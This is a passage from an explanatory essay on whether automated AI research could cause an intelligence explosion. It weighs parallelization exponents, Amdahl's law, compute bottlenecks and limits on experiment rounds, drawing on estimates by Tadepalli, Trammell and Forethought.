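Which case applies depends only on the ratio r = λη/β, which can be estimated from past growth without measuring λ, η and β separately. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli estimates the growth rate of efficiency at 0.92 a year, based mainly on the falling amount of computing that models need to reach a given test score, and that of effort at 0.86 a year, based on the number of staff at AI companies. These are rates of change in the natural logarithm, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and effort by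 about 2.4. The resulting estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Other central estimates in Tadepalli's comparison include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, so the evidence lies on both sides of the threshold of 1.

A low λ alone doesn't rule out an explosion. If researchers duplicated a lot of work in the past and progress was still fast, ideas must have been correspondingly easy to find. But this reasoning assumes that λ stays the same when the workforce grows far beyond anything in the data.

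Changing λ can also have a modest effect on forecasts. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)* considers lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in an earlier forecasting model, with everything else unchanged, and finds a delay of a few years.

### Work that can't be divided

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up when only part of a job can be shared among N workers. If a fraction s has to run in sequence, the speed-up is

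$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}.$$

With s = 10%, nine workers finish five times as fast as one, and 90 finish about nine times as fast, but no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast. The same formula applies when one part of the job gets faster and the rest doesn't. For the AI research agents that spent 67% to 83% of their time on experiments, infinitely fast thinking would make the work only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

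Tadepalli's model includes a softer version of this limit. AI can do a share α of research tasks, and humans have to do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research can exceed what the humans could produce alone by a factor of at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where σ measures how well more output on one task makes up for less on another. If nothing can make up for a missing task, σ is 0 and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks allows at most a tenfold gain. With Tadepalli's main value, σ = 0.61, the limit is about 370.

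An explosion in this model requires both α and efficiency to grow quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates α's growth from the increasing length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and finds that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit about 11-fold. The condition on efficiency failed more often than the one on α when he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the one on α in 37%, and only the one on efficiency in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and mostly come from research by humans. His model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

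Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* applies a similar framework to fields from software to cancer treatment. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

AI companies have published self-reported figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, but Tadepalli notes that each company uses different statistics. Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. It published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain to be automated. Such ratings track α but don't provide an estimate of λ, which would require comparing how different numbers of agents perform on the same work.

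### More copies or faster thinking

The exponent λ applies to extra copies of a researcher. A researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work, so her speed counts in full, at least for the thinking. With λ = 0.4, there are several ways to use 900 times as much thinking:

| Copies | Thinking speed | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 117 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 |

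A low λ therefore makes faster thinking more valuable relative to extra copies. A laboratory that could choose between them would run fewer, faster AI researchers, which weakens the argument that poor parallelization must keep progress slow.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each researcher considered the middle case, imagining 30 copies of every employee working at 30 times human speed while computing for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, well below the 117 in the table. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. If that were the only limit and the extra copies added nothing, then by Amdahl's law the share of work that faster thinking can't shorten would be about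 half for a speed-up of 2 and about 2% for a speed-up of 20.

These were rough guesses from a small sample, which the interviewers thought best represented researchers who expect fast progress. One of the five pointed out that experiments already queue for computing power. Another thought a large organization of AIs could remove much of the miscommunication that slows human companies.

#### The same question in reverse

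One thought experiment estimates how much automation would speed up AI research by first imagining a slowdown. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company with a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total amount of computing but only a week, a fifth as many staff and nobody above the median in ability. If SlowCorp would achieve less in its week than NormalCorp achieves in a tenth of its year, then time and talent matter a great deal, and the opposite changes should help about as much. AutomatedCorp, with 50 years of thinking time, 50 times the staff and only first-rate researchers, should therefore make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp.

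In terms of rounds, SlowCorp has to run the same experiments in about a fiftieth of the rounds. The comparison is useful because researchers can picture the change it describes. However, it works only if the length of experiments is ignored. Taking away 51 weeks removes time for training runs as well as for thought, whereas AI researchers who think 50 times faster still have to wait for a month-long training run to finish.

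Another objection is that NormalCorp's methods suit its mix of staff, time and computing. A company that had always had to work in one-week bursts would have developed shorter, more parallel training runs and more automatic testing. SlowCorp would then lose less than it seems to, and by symmetry AutomatedCorp would gain less. A large influx of AI researchers might also gain little at first and much more once they had reorganized the work.

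### A ceiling on useful research effort

A constant λ below 1 still allows progress of any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds.

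Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the *parallelization technology* for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. An accurate simulator of a production line would be such a technology, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents would be another.

The result depends on how quickly this technology improves. For a simple illustration, let R be the research inputs and P the most that researchers can use at once, and suppose that technology A grows at a rate proportional to min(R, P)/A. Let R grow as $A^{1.5}$, let R and P start out equal, and let A start by growing at 50% a year, compounded continuously. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

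| How P grows | Growth rate after technology improves 100-fold | Years for the first 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| As $A^{1.5}$ or faster, so P never limits research | 10 times the initial rate | 3.6 |
| As $A^{1.2}$, faster than technology but slower than R | 2.5 times | 6.0 |
| As A, just fast enough for steady growth | unchanged | 9.2 |

The first row is the conventional explosion. In the second, progress still accelerates but takes longer. In the third, growth doesn't keep accelerating, though automation can raise the growth rate when it begins if humans weren't already using all of P. Past data can't distinguish these cases if a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, as Trammell believes.

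#### Where the ceiling comes from

One of the two reasons Trammell gives for a limit on parallel AI research is the *serial depth* of experiments, whose steps have to run in order no matter how many chips are available. Faster chips could shorten the steps.

He also considers whether one could avoid the problem by using enough chips to try every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible settings. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

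The other limit is coordination, since a million AI researchers help only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects AI to be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Moving from human to AI researchers could therefore raise this limit sharply, but only once. Raising it further would be a research problem with the same limits as any other.

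#### Replies

Trammell's ceiling concerns the number of researchers, and he notes that AI could accelerate research in other ways. Each AI researcher could become better at judging which experiments are worth running. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this argument considerable weight. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

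The penalty for adding researchers may also be smaller for AI. When a field of human research grows quickly, the newcomers may be less able on average than the existing researchers, which lowers the measured λ. Copies of one AI system are equally able, but they tend to share ideas and biases, which makes duplication more likely. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones.

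Forethought argues that, in the economy, adding workers without adding equipment brings small gains at first and larger ones after firms change how they produce. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize their research in days or weeks instead of years. This would raise Trammell's ceiling quickly if the obstacle is how AIs coordinate their work, but it wouldn't shorten a training run whose steps have to follow one another.

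### A fixed supply of experiments

Limited computing restricts research differently from limited rounds. It caps how many experiments researchers can run, whatever the order. Forethought examines a standard formula for combining computing K and research labour L:

$$\text{speed of progress}=\left[\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Today's speed is 1, with K and L both equal to 1. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above $2^{-1/\rho}$.

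| ρ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 2 | 4 | 32 | 102 | 1,024 | no limit |

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion cite a study of American manufacturing that implies ρ of about −0.4, and so a maximum speed of about 6. Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It objects that in such studies the ratio of labour to equipment usually changes by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The exact value of ρ matters little at first but more as labour grows. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed of 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it gives 20 and 316.

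Even with ρ = 0, a fixed supply of experiments weakens the feedback loop, because progress in this formula then grows only as the square root of labour. That would halve Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 to about 0.54. Forethought replies that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, so labour and experiments would grow together.

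This reply depends on small experiments being good enough. If only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, better algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing, but algorithms have kept improving. However, one researcher said in an interview that some methods work only at large scale, and that training with human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2.

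Forethought very tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion despite computing limits. It defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in *effective training compute* (the computing used for training, adjusted for better algorithms) in under a year without more hardware.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in other fields as well as software. In the model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if AI automates further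 tasks quickly enough.

That condition concerns which tasks AI can do, not how many AI researchers can work on a task at once. Trammell says that models of technological development have left out parallelization technology entirely. The six-year figure is therefore better read as assuming that research can absorb the extra effort than as evidence that it can.

### How far the theorems on rounds apply

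In the mathematical problems from earlier sections, λ is rarely constant as machines are added. In the search for a faulty version, the exponent for a small increase in width is about 0.38 with 10 machines, 0.14 with 1,000 and 0.07 with a million. In model training, the exponent is 0.91 at a tenth of the critical batch size, 0.5 at the critical size and 0.09 at ten times that size. For a chain of links that could lead anywhere, it stays near 0 until the batch covers a substantial share of the possibilities. These results support Trammell's doubts about extending a constant exponent to a workforce thousands of times larger.

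They also show that better parallelization technology could reduce the number of rounds without extra machines. A better kind of question can remove nearly all the rounds of a search, and a more accurate simulator can remove most of the rounds of a chain.

#### Assumptions that understate parallel research

The lower bounds mostly assume a black box. AI researchers, however, write the programs they study and can often work out part of an answer from theory. They can also test an idea on a small model first, which simulates the experiment with less compute if the result carries over to larger models.

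Many of the bounds also describe worst cases, such as the hidden directions in convex optimization. Nobody has shown that researchers have to find improvements to AI systems in as strict an order. Some improvements may be independent, like the laboratory's hundred goals, and researchers can pursue those at once.

A lower bound on the number of rounds also applies only to a fixed task, and a laboratory can change its goal. Forethought argues that better training data, better experiments and better software around a model are separate routes to more capable AI, so only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. A bound proved for one route doesn't apply to the others.

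#### Assumptions that overstate it

The theorems often allow a very large number of experiments in each round, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can't reduce the number of rounds that way. If it does a hundred times as many training runs at once, each gets a hundredth as much computing power.

In a software explosion, the main way to widen a round is to make experiments more efficient. If research behaved like the search for a faulty version, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 experiments would raise the speed-up only from about 10 times to 11 times. With a constant λ of 0.4, the same doubling would make progress 32% faster.

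The theorems also assume a single planner who never repeats a query by accident and takes no time to choose the next batch. The teams of agents described above repeated work and spent time coordinating.

The planner also knows from the start which queries she could make, whereas a researcher often can't know all her possible experiments in advance, because an experiment may depend on a tool or an idea from an earlier one.

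#### Whether intelligence can replace rounds

The bounds count only queries, so they hold however intelligent the experimenter is. If a task is a black box, even an AI far more capable than any human needs as many rounds as the theorem requires. Greater intelligence reduces the number of rounds only by making the task less of a black box, for example by predicting results well enough that an experiment merely confirms them.

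The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought a few experiments matter much more than the rest, so AI researchers might run a much larger share of those few.
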